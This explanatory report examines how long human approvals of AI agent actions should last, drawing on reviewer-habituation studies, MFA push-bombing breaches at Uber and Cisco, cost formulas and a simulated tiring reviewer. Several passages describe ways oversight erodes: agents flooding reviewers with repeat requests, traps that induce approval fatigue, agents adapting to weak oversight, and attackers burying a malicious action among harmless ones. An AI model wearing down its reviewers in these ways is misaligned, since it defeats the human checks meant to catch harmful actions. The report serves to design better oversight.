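A one-session experiment can't show what happens over months. The closest evidence on that comes from developers who review code written by AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used records from public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and review each other's changes, to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 changes proposed by agents. Together they did 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

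The researchers split each person's reviews into an early half and a late half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early halves to 36.8% in the late ones. Between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

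Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code. The average fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and the people whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation better than earned trust, because a reviewer who had come to trust the agents would approve more often but still inspect the code as closely as before.

The comments are weak evidence that reviewers became less careful, because they record what a reviewer thought worth saying, not how carefully the reviewer read. If the agents' code improved, an equally careful reviewer would approve more of it and complain less. Improvement is a serious possibility, since the four main agents all received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality over time, and they acknowledge that the rise in approvals would be rational if the agents did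 improve.

The researchers' other checks narrow the possible explanations, but they don't settle whether reviewers had stopped looking closely at agents' code or the code was getting better. The typical change didn't get smaller, so reviewers weren't just seeing easier work. They also weren't becoming lenient in general, because approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose. We would expect that contrast under either explanation. The researchers also report that approval followed each reviewer's experience more than the calendar date, but the two are hard to separate because experience only grows as the date advances, and the median reviewer in the study had just 17 reviews.

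It's also hard to call these reviewers rubber-stampers, because even in the last tenth, most of their reviews weren't approvals. The median time from the opening of a change to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that a growing backlog may be responsible, with reviewers spending less time on the code once they reach it.

A backlog like that would matter for the approval window even if every reviewer stayed alert, because the information in a request gets older while it waits. A shorter window is meant to keep approvals based on recent information, but if it adds enough requests to slow the reviewer down, each approval may rest on older information than before.

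### The missing experiment

A company choosing an approval window would most like to know how shortening it changes the catch rate. No published study seems to have measured this, but two experiments come close because both changed how or when an agent asked for approval.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve or reject all 18. For a second group, a language model let eight routine actions through and left the other 10, including all seven that overreached, for the participant to decide. Participants in a third group set their own rules in advance and then received about 11 requests each on average.

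The second and third groups received fewer requests than the first but stopped fewer of the bad actions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fewer requests made people more alert. The first group stopped 59.6%, the second 53.9% and the third about 40%. In most of the third group's failures, the participant had chosen to be asked and then said yes. However, the designs differed in more than the number of requests, so the result doesn't show that fewer requests made people careless. The sessions also lasted only about 11 minutes, which is little time for anyone to tire. Participants in the first group were clearly reading at least some of the requests, because 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% approved a public post about the user's travels.

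In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 participants repair an agent's mistakes either at the end of a task or at intermediate points chosen to save time. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. These results are useful for deciding where to put a checkpoint, but the researchers didn't measure the share of bad actions that people caught.

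In the missing experiment, researchers would randomly assign reviewers to approval windows of, say, two minutes, 15 minutes and an hour, and make some approvals go stale at random points in the day. They would count every stale action that went through, whether because the old approval hadn't expired or because the reviewer approved it again. Measuring only the catch rate wouldn't be enough, because a reviewer with a very long window might catch every stale request they receive but rarely receive one.

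A study would need more reviewers to detect a smaller effect. If each reviewer saw one stale request, about 100 reviewers per window length would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%. Detecting a fall from 17% to 14% with the same probability would take about 2,300 reviewers per window length.

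## Push-bombing and floods of requests

Extra approval requests can come from people hoping for a careless yes, as well as from agents doing their jobs. The best records of this come from sign-in systems. Many companies use multi-factor authentication (MFA), in which a password alone isn't enough. After someone enters the password, an app on the account owner's phone may ask the owner to approve the sign-in. In push-bombing, an intruder who already has the password triggers repeated approval requests until the owner accepts one.

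### Uber and Cisco

An intruder got into Uber this way in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the intruder had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web, after malware on the contractor's own device exposed it. The intruder then tried repeatedly to sign in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. This kept the intruder out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted a request.

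From there the intruder got into several other employees' accounts and gained wider permissions in internal tools, including Slack. Uber found that the intruder had downloaded some Slack messages and had viewed or downloaded information from its finance team's invoice tool. It had found no sign that the intruder had accessed its public-facing systems, users' accounts or the databases that hold card numbers and trip histories, but was still investigating.

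The intruder's account differs from Uber's, which mentions no text messages. HALOCK's *Uber is taken for a ride by a hacker again* says the intruder claimed to have texted an employee while posing as corporate IT and persuaded the employee to reveal a password. WWPass' *What Uber’s latest hack means for multi-factor authentication* repeats early reports that the texts came after several approval requests and urged the employee to accept. Schneier on Security's *Massive Data Breach at Uber* (2022) quotes a security engineer who had corresponded with the supposed intruder as saying that the attackers "pretty much have full access to Uber", but Uber's later findings don't support that.

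Whether the intruder sent the texts affects what the case can show. If the intruder did, the contractor may have accepted because someone posing as a colleague gave a reason, and the repeated requests may only have made the story more believable.

Cisco confirmed deception of this kind in a breach it discovered in May 2022, which its security research group described in a report (Cisco Talos, 2022). The intruder had taken over an employee's personal Google account, where the employee's browser had saved the Cisco password. The intruder then sent the employee many approval requests, while callers posed as support organisations that the employee trusted. The employee reported several calls over several days. The employee eventually accepted a request, but the report doesn't separate the effect of the calls from that of the requests.

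The Cisco intruder then registered new devices for approving sign-ins, so the one sign-in the employee had approved let the intruder approve more. A short approval window does little to prevent this, because any lasting powers the approved action creates remain after the approval expires.

### How repetition gets a yes

In both cases, the requests came from intruders trying to sign in, not from approvals expiring, so we can't use these breaches to judge the drawbacks of a short approval window. Push-bombing also worked both times, and attempts that fail because a contractor ignores 30 requests don't get news coverage.

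Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* covers 15,000 push-based attacks, both failed and successful, from June 2023 to May 2024. The data was collected by the team behind Duo, Cisco's sign-in product. Users accepted 5% of the attacks, but accepted fraudulent requests were still the underlying cause of 25% of the incidents that Cisco's response team handled in the first three months of 2024. Most of the users who accepted had received between one and five requests, and a very small number had received 20 to 50.

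An employee who gives in after the fortieth request is therefore unusual in this data. Persistence may still work, because most senders seem to have moved on to someone else after a few tries. To find out whether repeated requests make people more likely to accept, we would need the acceptance rate for each successive request among people who were still receiving them.

For the first request, there is a figure. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, a post on a Microsoft blog, reported that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. Suppose that every later request also has a 1% chance, so that nobody gets tired or habituated. The chance of at least one yes after n requests is

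1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 4.9% after five requests, 18% after 20 and 39% after 50. Repetition can extract a yes from people whose attention never declines, because it gives them more chances to make a mistake. (The 4.9% is close to Duo's 5%, but this is probably a coincidence. The users were different, and someone who has recognised one fraudulent request is more likely to refuse the next.)

Timing may matter as well. In the US data, fraudulent requests peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people sign in for the day and expect a request. Cisco Talos presumes that the senders wanted to blend in, but gives no acceptance rates by hour, so it isn't clear whether this worked. According to *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, some users accept by accident or to stop the notifications, and others assume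 that one of the requests is genuine.

A short approval window could make that confusion more likely. Someone who gets one approval request a week will probably wonder about a second. But in the hypothetical day of payments, a standing grant with a two-minute window produced 240 requests, and the manager would have little reason to question one more. Neither breach involved a change in how often people received genuine requests, so how much this raises the risk is unknown.

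### Why a short request timeout doesn't help much

Duo's requests expire after 60 seconds, and when fraudulent requests failed, it was most often because nobody responded. But most requests in a single attack came within 60 seconds of each other. The timeout ended each request but didn't stop the sender from making another.

A shorter timeout can increase the number of requests. If a sender waits for each request to expire before sending another, a 60-second timeout allows 10 requests in ten minutes and a 15-second timeout allows 40. The phone has a live request on it the whole time in both cases, but it buzzes four times as often with the shorter timeout.

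A short timeout does clear old requests, so someone who picks up the phone an hour after the sender has given up won't find one still waiting for approval.

### Remedies for sign-in systems

With number matching, the sign-in screen shows a number that the user must type into the phone app. During push-bombing, the intruder sees that screen and the account's owner doesn't, so the owner can't approve a request by accident or to stop the notifications. CISA adds that every attempt generates a new number, which makes sending more requests ineffective. A user who guessed a four-digit code, the length Cisco Talos mentions for Duo, would be right about once in 10,000 tries.

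Number matching protects users by tying each approval to a particular session, and typing the number is only a means to that. Weinert counts entering a PIN as a simple approval because, although it takes some effort, it doesn't tell the user which session they are approving. Microsoft turned on number matching for all requests from its Authenticator app, with no opt-out, though some older server software still shows a plain choice between Approve and Deny. Microsoft (2025) later replaced the typing with a Yes or No prompt for many people who sign in on the same phone that runs the app, because the notification was covering the number they had to copy. Microsoft argues that this adds no risk, since the prompt appears only on the device that started the sign-in.

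CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022) rates number matching as resistant to push-bombing but vulnerable to phishing, in which someone tricks the user into giving away what the sign-in requires. Number matching would probably have protected Uber's contractor if the contractor accepted only because the requests kept coming. It would have been less reliable at Cisco, because the callers were already talking to the employee. Neither CISA's fact sheets nor Microsoft's documentation reports how many fraudulent approvals number matching prevents, so the case for it is based on how it works.

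Limiting requests gives people fewer chances to approve one by mistake. If each request has a 1% chance of mistaken approval, a cap of five reduces the risk of at least one mistake from 39% over 50 requests to about 5%. But most people who accepted a request in the Duo data had received no more than five, so this cap would have stopped few of the successful attacks. A cap for each person also doesn't stop a sender from spreading requests across many people, and it may lock out the real user while it is in force.

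Failed requests can still be a useful warning. A sign-in request normally goes out only after someone has entered the right password, so an unexpected one may mean the password has leaked. CISA advises companies to investigate the requests that users deny. Users in the Duo data mostly didn't respond at all, so companies should probably look into runs of unanswered requests too.

Details about a sign-in attempt can help the user recognise a fraudulent request. Ping Identity, which sells sign-in software, recommends showing details such as the location, device type and time of the attempt. An unfamiliar city might alert the user to an intruder, but only if the user reads the request, which frequent requests may make less likely.

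Phishing-resistant sign-in doesn't send approval requests, so an intruder can't flood the user with them. Instead, the user signs in with a physical security key, a smart card or hardware built into the device. CISA calls this the gold standard and lists push-bombing as "not applicable" to it. CISA recommends number matching as an interim measure, because some systems don't support phishing-resistant methods and moving all staff to them at once can be difficult.

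Cisco Talos has seen some intruders avoid the approval step by stealing the token that a browser keeps after sign-in. A short window helps here because the stolen token stops working sooner.

### When the agent sends the requests

An agent can flood its reviewer with requests even if no one has stolen a password. For example, a malfunctioning agent might retry every action the reviewer refuses. If the reviewer refuses a bad request nine times in ten, and each decision is independent, the agent has a 65% chance of getting at least one approval in ten tries.

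An outsider could also manipulate an agent into doing this. In *AI Agent Traps* (Google DeepMind, 2026), Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues classify the ways people can plant content on web pages and elsewhere to manipulate agents that read it. Most of their categories target the agent, but "human-in-the-loop traps" target the person overseeing it. They expect that future traps may lead an agent to produce output designed to cause approval fatigue, or to present harmless-looking technical summaries that a non-expert would probably authorise.

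This is a forecast, and Franklin and colleagues call such attacks "largely unexplored". The early evidence they cite is about misleading output, not floods of requests. In one incident report, hidden text made AI summarising tools present ransomware commands to users as a fix.

*Are You Sure?* (2026) tested people working with compromised agents in nine scenarios, from software development to healthcare, and found widespread susceptibility. This suggests that people often miss manipulation by an agent, but it doesn't show how much a flood of requests would add to the problem. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer flooded with requests but did not test people.

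Oversight could also weaken without an attacker. Mitchell and colleagues propose monitoring whether an agent's style changes as its user shows signs of fatigue, for instance by becoming more confident or easier to skim. Such a change could mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight or encouraging it.

Some of the sign-in remedies work less well for agents. Someone who receives a sign-in request only needs to know whether they are signing in at that moment, and Uber's contractor could have refused the intruder's requests because he wasn't. A manager who has told an agent to pay invoices expects requests, so another one is little sign that something is wrong, and the manager has to judge whether the payment is right. Number matching could confirm that a request comes from the manager's own session with the agent, but the number would also match if the agent in that session had been manipulated.

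Limits on requests may work better for agents than for sign-ins, because the harness has a record of when each approval expired and can tell a renewal from an unexplained repeat. In the hypothetical day, single-use approvals with a 15-minute window should produce 25 requests. If the agent makes 60, the harness could pause it and alert someone other than the manager who has been answering them.

The harness could also keep a refusal in force until a relevant fact changes. An agent that asked again about the same payment would then get the same answer without interrupting the manager. The harness would have to compare the payments themselves, since an agent can describe the same payment in different words.

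## Calculating how long an approval should last

A company choosing an approval window has to weigh the harm from stale approvals against the burden of extra requests. Fairly simple formulas can do this, but nobody seems to have measured their inputs for AI agents. The delays, drift rates and costs in the examples here are therefore invented, and the resulting windows are illustrations. The examples are more useful for showing how the window changes when one of the assumptions changes.

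### Single-use approvals

Suppose an agent's approved actions wait 20 minutes on average before dispatch, and the facts behind an approval change, or drift, once every 10 hours on average. We assume both times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of dispatch or drift in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the approval has already waited. If the approval expires before dispatch, the agent asks again and a new wait begins, independent of the last one. We start with a perfect reviewer, who notices any drift when answering a repeat request.

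The chance that an action goes out within a window of W minutes is

1 − e^(−W/20),

which is 95% for a 60-minute window and 53% for a 15-minute one. If we ignore the few actions that the reviewer refuses the second time, the number of requests per completed action is 1 divided by that chance. It rises from 1.05 to 1.90 when the company cuts the window from 60 minutes to 15.

An action is stale if drift occurs before dispatch. For short waits, the probability of this is roughly the wait divided by 600 minutes. Actions dispatched under the 60-minute window have waited 16.9 minutes on average, and those dispatched under the 15-minute window have waited 6.6 minutes. The exact calculation gives 2.7% stale actions with the 60-minute window and 1.1% with the 15-minute window. With no expiry, 3.2% would be stale. The 60-minute window makes little difference because only one action in 20 waits longer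 than an hour.

If each request costs $2 of the reviewer's time, the shorter window costs about $1.70 more per action and prevents about 1.7 stale actions in every 100. It saves money overall if a stale action does more than about $100 of damage.

A less careful reviewer changes this a lot. The last row of the table is for a reviewer who refuses only 13.6% of stale requests. That figure is a stand-in, taken from the catch rate Anthropic measured for dangerous commands.

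| | 60-minute window | 15-minute window |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per completed action | 1.05 | 1.90 |
| Stale actions if the reviewer catches all drift | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Stale actions if the reviewer catches 13.6% of drift | 3.2% | 2.7% |

The company pays for nearly as many extra requests as before, but they prevent only a quarter as many stale actions. A stale action would have to cause at least about $400 in damage to justify the shorter window.

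The results also depend on how soon the agent acts after a repeat request is approved. In the hypothetical day of 20 payments, it paid immediately. If we assume that here, the 15-minute window needs only 1.47 requests per action, and with a perfect reviewer 0.6% of actions are stale. But an outside schedule can prevent the agent from acting immediately. If the manager approves a payment at 5 p.m. and the payment system runs at midnight, a 15-minute approval will expire before the run, and so will every renewal until 11.45 p.m.

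### Standing grants

Under a standing grant, drift can go on doing harm until someone notices it. The calculation needs five quantities:

- c, the cost of asking for one renewal
- λ, the number of harmful changes per hour, on average
- L, the harm per hour from such a change until someone notices it
- q, the reviewer's catch rate
- W, the window in hours

If the agent works continuously and asks for renewal whenever the grant expires, requests cost c/W per hour.

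To work out the harm, suppose that drift occurs at some point during a window. On average, the next renewal is half a window away, and the reviewer catches the problem then with probability q. If the reviewer misses it, the harm continues for another whole window until the next renewal. It takes 1/q renewals on average to catch the problem, so there are 1/q − 1 whole windows after the first half. The average time from drift to discovery is

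W/2 + (1/q − 1)W = W(1/q − 1/2).

Multiplying this by λ and L gives the harm per hour of operation, so the total cost per hour is about

c/W + λLW(1/q − 1/2).

The first part falls as the window gets longer and the second part rises. The total is lowest when

W = √(c / (λL(1/q − 1/2))).

Suppose a renewal takes two minutes of a manager's time at $60 an hour, so it costs $2. Harmful changes occur once every 100 hours, so λ is 0.01, and each costs $500 an hour until someone notices it. The best approval window is then 54 minutes if the reviewer catches every harmful change, and 14.5 minutes if the reviewer catches 13.6% of them.

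| Catch rate | Best window | Average time from drift to discovery | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54 minutes | 27 minutes | $4.47 |
| 50% | 31 minutes | 46 minutes | $7.75 |
| 17% | 16 minutes | 88 minutes | $14.67 |
| 13.6% | 14.5 minutes | 99 minutes | $16.56 |
| 5% | 9 minutes | 168 minutes | $27.93 |

Sending approval requests more often helps more when the reviewer is bad at answering them, because each miss lets the harm run for another whole window. Cutting the window from an hour to half an hour brings discovery forward by an average of 15 minutes with a perfect reviewer, and by almost three and a half hours with a reviewer who catches the harm 13.6% of the time.

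In the single-use example, by contrast, a careless reviewer made the short window less worthwhile. The action happens only once, often soon after the reviewer has missed the problem, and the damage is then complete. Under a standing grant, the reviewer has more chances to limit the damage, and a shorter window brings those chances closer together.

Requesting renewal more often makes the best use of a poor reviewer but doesn't make up for the poor reviewing. Even with the ideal window, the reviewer who catches 13.6% costs the company almost four times as much as the perfect one. At $500 an hour, the company would lose the same $16.56 if it never asked for renewal and something else, such as a reconciliation of its accounts, found each problem after 3.3 hours on average. If the reconciliation is faster than that, the company would do better to rely on it than on this reviewer's renewals.

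The company doesn't need precise figures to use the formula. Because the formula takes a square root, drift has to become four times as frequent before the best window halves. The cost rises slowly near the minimum, so a window half or twice as long as the best one costs only 25% more. Choosing 54 minutes for a reviewer whose best window is 14.5 minutes roughly doubles the cost.

### Checkpoints and leases

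People who run long computations have a similar problem. They save the computation's state periodically so that it can resume from the last save after a crash. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to redo. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) discusses a well-known approximation by Young for the best interval between saves, √(2Cμ), where C is the time a save takes and μ is the average time between failures.

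With a perfect reviewer, the approval formula reduces to Young's. A request costs $2 and harm costs $500 an hour, so C is 2/500, or 0.004 hours (14.4 seconds). With μ at 100 hours, the approval should last √(2 × 0.004 × 100) = 0.89 hours, or 54 minutes. In the checkpointing analysis, the average loss is half an interval whatever the distribution of failures. By the same reasoning, the W/2 in the approval formula doesn't require drift to be exponential.

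*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's formula also gives nearly the best interval when errors are detected late, as long as the time between errors is much longer than the time it takes to detect them. In that analysis, the delay in detection doesn't depend on how often the computation saves its state, but a careless reviewer's delay grows with the window. Someone who misses a problem six times lets it run for six more windows, which is why the approval formula includes the catch rate.

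In the same analysis, waste is lowest when the cost of renewals equals the loss from drift, so a company can check its window without solving for W. If it spends much more on renewals than it loses to drift, it should lengthen the window, and if it loses much more to drift, it should shorten it. This test assumes that the reviewer's catch rate stays the same when the window changes.

Time limits on permissions have a precedent in file systems. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) studied computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A lease lets a computer use its copy for a fixed term without checking whether the file has changed. Short leases create more renewal traffic, while long ones can delay other people who want to change the file.

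They modelled the traffic and tested part of the model on a record of file use from V, an experimental operating system. Each computer read files 0.864 times a second. Without leases, every read requires a check with the server. With a lease of t seconds, one check covers about 1 + 0.864t reads, so a 10-second lease cuts the checks to about a tenth. Total traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so a longer term would have reduced it little further.

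Renewals of a standing grant show the same diminishing returns. Over an eight-hour day, lengthening the window from 5 to 15 minutes saves reviewers 64 requests, but lengthening it from 60 to 120 minutes saves them only four.

Gray and Cheriton also suggested that the server set each file's term based on how people use it, with a term of zero for files that many people keep changing. A company could likewise give a longer grant for a vendor whose record rarely changes than for spending from a shared budget. Shraga and colleagues apply a similar idea to individual approvals, estimating each one's validity horizon from margin and volatility.

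But while a lease lasts, the server can't change the file unless the holder agrees, so the holder's local copy stays correct. A manager's approval offers no such protection, because the compliance team can still block the vendor while the approval is valid. An approval that lasts too long can therefore cause a wrong payment, whereas a lease that lasts too long mostly causes delay.

### When more requests lower the catch rate

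The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but the rate might fall as requests increase. Suppose a company cuts the window on a standing grant from 60 minutes to 6, so requests rise tenfold, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 17% to 5%. Anthropic reported these rates for the early and late parts of its testers' sessions.

The reviewer still finds lasting problems sooner, with the average time from drift to discovery falling from 5.4 hours to just under two. The reviewer is less likely to catch the problem on each request, but sees ten times as many requests. The catch rate would have to fall to about 1.8% before the shorter window lost this advantage.

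Faster discovery may not be worth the cost, though. With the same invented costs, harm from drift falls from $26.91 to $9.75 an hour, but the cost of requests rises from $2 to $20, with a manager spending 20 minutes of every hour answering them. The total rises from $28.91 to $29.75.

The shorter window does worse when the harm happens all at once. Suppose the agent asks to delete a customer database that the company still needs and can't restore. The reviewer has a 17% chance of stopping the deletion under the longer window but only 5% under the shorter one, because the earlier, unrelated requests have lowered the catch rate. Once the database is gone, later requests can't help.

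Many cases mix the two kinds of harm. Each payment to a blocked vendor may be impossible to recover, but catching the problem after the third payment still prevents the fourth. Renewing a standing grant gives a chance to prevent only the harm that is still ahead, so renewals help little if the first action does nearly all the damage.

### Two doubts about the catch rate

The formula also assumes that each renewal is an independent chance to catch the problem, which is unlikely when the same person reviews each one. If a manager overlooks the blocked vendor at 10.45 because the request doesn't show the vendor's status, they will probably overlook it again at 11.00 for the same reason.

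Suppose reviewers have a 25% chance of catching a change at each renewal for half of all changes, and only a 2.2% chance for the other half, which are harder to see. The average catch rate is still 13.6%, but the easier changes take an average of four renewals to catch and the harder ones take about 45. The overall average is about 25 renewals, compared with 7.4 if every change were equally visible.

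If we put that average into the formula, the best window falls from 14.5 minutes to about eight. But shortening the window would be a strange way to deal with requests that omit what has changed. It would be better to show the vendor's status in the request. If the status never appears, no window is short enough, and a second reviewer may not help either, since both people would be reading the same incomplete request.

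The fall from 17% to 5% also may not apply to a tenfold increase in the rate of requests, because Anthropic compared early requests with later ones, not people who received requests at different rates.

The result would also depend on whether attention recovers overnight. If it does, a manager renewing approvals hourly over an eight-hour day would receive eight requests and never reach 50. With six-minute windows, the manager would receive 80 and pass 50 after five hours. If the catch rate were 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% for the other 30, the day's average would be 12.5%, much higher than the 5% we assumed for the shorter window.

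If attention doesn't recover, the manager with hourly renewals would reach the fiftieth request on the seventh working day, so the longer window would only delay the decline.

Records of people reviewing agents' code give some support to the second possibility. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers to predict approval from the number of earlier reviews and the date. The number of earlier reviews had an average coefficient of +0.11, while the coefficient for the date was close to zero, at −0.007. But these figures are about approval rates, and a higher approval rate doesn't establish a lower catch rate.

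### Choosing checkpoints in a long task

Zhou and colleagues calculated when an agent should stop and ask during a task with many steps in order to finish it correctly in the least time. They assumed that each step has a known chance of success and that once one step goes wrong, every later step is wrong too.

The model is based on observations of eight people supervising agents. They usually checked the result first. If it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid the work from that point.

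The calculation starts from a step that the user has already confirmed and considers each later step as the next place to ask. For each candidate, it adds the time needed to check the work there to the expected cost of what happens next:

- If everything is correct, the remaining cost is the shortest expected time from that checkpoint to the end.
- If something is wrong, the cost includes finding the first error, correcting it and redoing the work. The calculation then adds the shortest expected time from just before the error to the end.

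The best next checkpoint depends on the best checkpoints after it, so the algorithm starts at the end of the task, where the user always checks, and works backwards. This method, called dynamic programming, avoids comparing every possible schedule separately.

In their five-step example, the steps succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the algorithm asks again after steps 2 and 3 and then waits until the end of step 5, a schedule that a fixed interval couldn't produce.

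In simulations of a 16-step image-editing task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when the agent succeeded at each step 70% of the time or less, and only at the end when it succeeded 99% of the time. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered there. When each check took longer, the model spaced them further apart, just as a higher cost per request lengthens the window in the standing-grant formula.

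Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The average time per task fell from 264.7 seconds when people checked only at the end to 228.9 seconds with the schedules, which is the 13.54% reduction.

Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error occurred early in the task and by about 2% when it occurred in the middle. When the error occurred late, the checks added 4.5% to the time, because the earlier ones had found nothing and the user would soon have seen the error anyway.

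Each check also took 38% less time on average than a check of the whole task, since the user had fewer steps to consider. The standing-grant formula leaves this out because it treats every request as taking the same time to review. If a renewal after 15 minutes is quicker to review than one after an hour, because less has happened, the best window is shorter than the formula gives. A renewal that only repeats the original request wouldn't save time in this way.

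The model is less useful for deciding how long to trust an approval. It assumes that work stays correct once the user has confirmed it, so it leaves out drift. It also assumes that users recognise an error at a checkpoint, but in the researchers' preliminary study, people missed an error in five of 40 trials. In the main experiment, each participant encountered an error in six out of seven trials, whereas most renewal requests will have nothing wrong with them.

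The calculation measures costs in time, so the worst outcome it covers is the agent having to redo the work. Checking only at the end may suit an agent filling a shopping cart, but not one that might send a confidential email at step 3. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other costs and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) models imperfect checks with a number between 0 and 1, the share of the error that remains after a person reviews the work. But the number of checks is an input, based on how often the person is willing or able to look. A company can use the model to help place ten checks, but not to decide whether a careless reviewer should have 20.

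### Simulating a reviewer who tires

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan models a reviewer whose catch rate falls as requests accumulate. The model is about which actions need approval, not how long approvals last, but it shows what can happen when more frequent requests make each of the reviewer's decisions worse.

Turan labelled 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval or too dangerous to allow. Many of the actions were chosen to be difficult. An automated guard gives each action a risk score and sends any that score above a threshold to the reviewer. The rest go ahead. With a lower threshold, fewer dangerous actions bypass the reviewer, but the reviewer has more to read.

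The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%, where it stays. With a capacity of 25, the rate reaches 20% after 65 requests. If the guard sends all 125 actions for review, the reviewer has a catch rate of 20% for roughly the last 60.

The simulation compared sending everything with the threshold that let the fewest dangerous actions through. (Here "dangerous" includes the actions labelled as needing approval.)

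| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the company does better by letting 36% of actions skip review, even though some of those are dangerous. The standing-grant formula seems to give the opposite result, with more requests when the reviewer is poor, but it keeps the catch rate constant. Turan's actions also get only one review each, so a miss can't be put right at the next renewal, as with the deleted database.

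Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, and the result depends on that assumption. If the catch rate stayed constant at any level above zero, sending every action to the reviewer would let the fewest dangerous ones through, because even a poor reviewer stops some of them. Turan says the simulation can show only the shape of the trade-off, and proposes a study of real reviewers to measure the curve.

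The curve also sets a high catch rate for the reviewer. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, while Turan's reviewer still catches 20% when exhausted. The two rates aren't exactly comparable, because Turan's actions are a different and deliberately difficult set. But if real reviewers start near 17%, their catch rate has much less room to fall, and sending them fewer requests would help less than the simulation suggests.

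Turan used the same curve to simulate an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. The reviewer's capacity is again 25. One guard sends 88% of routine actions for review, and the other sends 26%.

With the first guard, 50 harmless actions produce about 44 requests, and the attack then succeeds 40% of the time. With the second, they produce only about 13 requests, so the reviewer is still fresh and catches the malicious action. The attacker then needs about 100 harmless actions to use up the reviewer's capacity. The attack succeeds 10% of the time after about 110 harmless actions and about 80% of the time after about 250, which is the maximum under either guard.

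The second guard therefore makes the attacker work harder but doesn't remove the threat. The attacker's early success rate of 0% also depends on the malicious action always reaching the reviewer. A guard sends fewer routine actions for review by raising its threshold, and a well-disguised malicious action might score below that threshold and never reach the reviewer.

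## Approval lifetimes in deployed systems

Companies and regulators have had to choose durations without the measurements a formula would need. Their choices range from five minutes to 180 days, partly because the limits don't all apply to the same thing.

### Remembered passwords and signed-in sessions

On Linux and similar systems, the sudo command lets a user run another command with an administrator's powers after typing a password. By default, sudo doesn't ask for the password again for five minutes, according to the Linux manual page *sudoers_timestamp(5)*. Debian's *sudoers_timestamp*, for an older release, gives 15 minutes. Fedora's *sudo timeout* explains that if someone leaves a computer unlocked, an attacker could use the remembered password. None of these documents offers evidence that five minutes is safer than 15.

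During those minutes, the user can run any command sudo allows them, so the remembered password works as a broad standing approval. This is tolerable when the user types each command, because typing it is also a decision to run it. An agent in the same terminal might be able to use the remembered password to run a command the user has never seen.

Limits on signed-in sessions are longer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the sign-in rules that federal agencies follow. The current edition replaced the draft of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024) in July 2025. It has three levels of assurance, and NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* gives the time limits for each:

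- At the lowest level, a session should last no more than 30 days.
- At the middle level, it should last no more than 24 hours, or one hour without activity.
- At the highest level, it must last no more than 12 hours, and should end after 15 minutes without activity.

The 12-hour limit is the only mandatory figure. At the other two levels, an agency must set an overall limit, but NIST only recommends how long it should be. An earlier edition, NIST's *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, required people at the middle level to sign in again after 12 hours, or after 30 minutes without activity. NIST has since doubled both limits and made them advisory.

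NIST's *Session Management* gives a reason not to make people sign in constantly. They find it so inconvenient that they look for workarounds, such as storing the PIN that unlocks their sign-in device. The system then can't tell whether they meant to sign in or how recently they did. This is a reason to have sessions, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 24 hours rather than 12 or 48, and NIST cites no study for the figures.

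### Why signing in again isn't approval

These numbers don't directly apply to an agent's approval window because they serve a different purpose. NIST requires people to sign in again to confirm that they are still present, for example that they haven't walked away without logging out. The limit depends on how soon someone else might be at the keyboard.

In the invoice example, suppose the company makes the manager sign in again at 10:40. This shows that the manager is at the computer, but the manager hasn't looked at the invoice since 10:05, and the compliance team blocked the vendor at 10:30. If the agent treats the new sign-in as a renewed approval, it will pay the blocked vendor at 10:45 with a fresh timestamp in the log. Conversely, if the manager approves the payment and then goes to lunch, the session may end for inactivity even though the approval is still right.

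The inactivity limit is particularly hard to apply to agents. It is meant to end a session when the person stops using it, but an agent might keep the session active after the person has gone home. NIST warns about a similar mistake with access tokens, which let software use a service on someone's behalf. A token can stay valid long after the person has left, so a service must not treat the token alone as a sign that the person is present.

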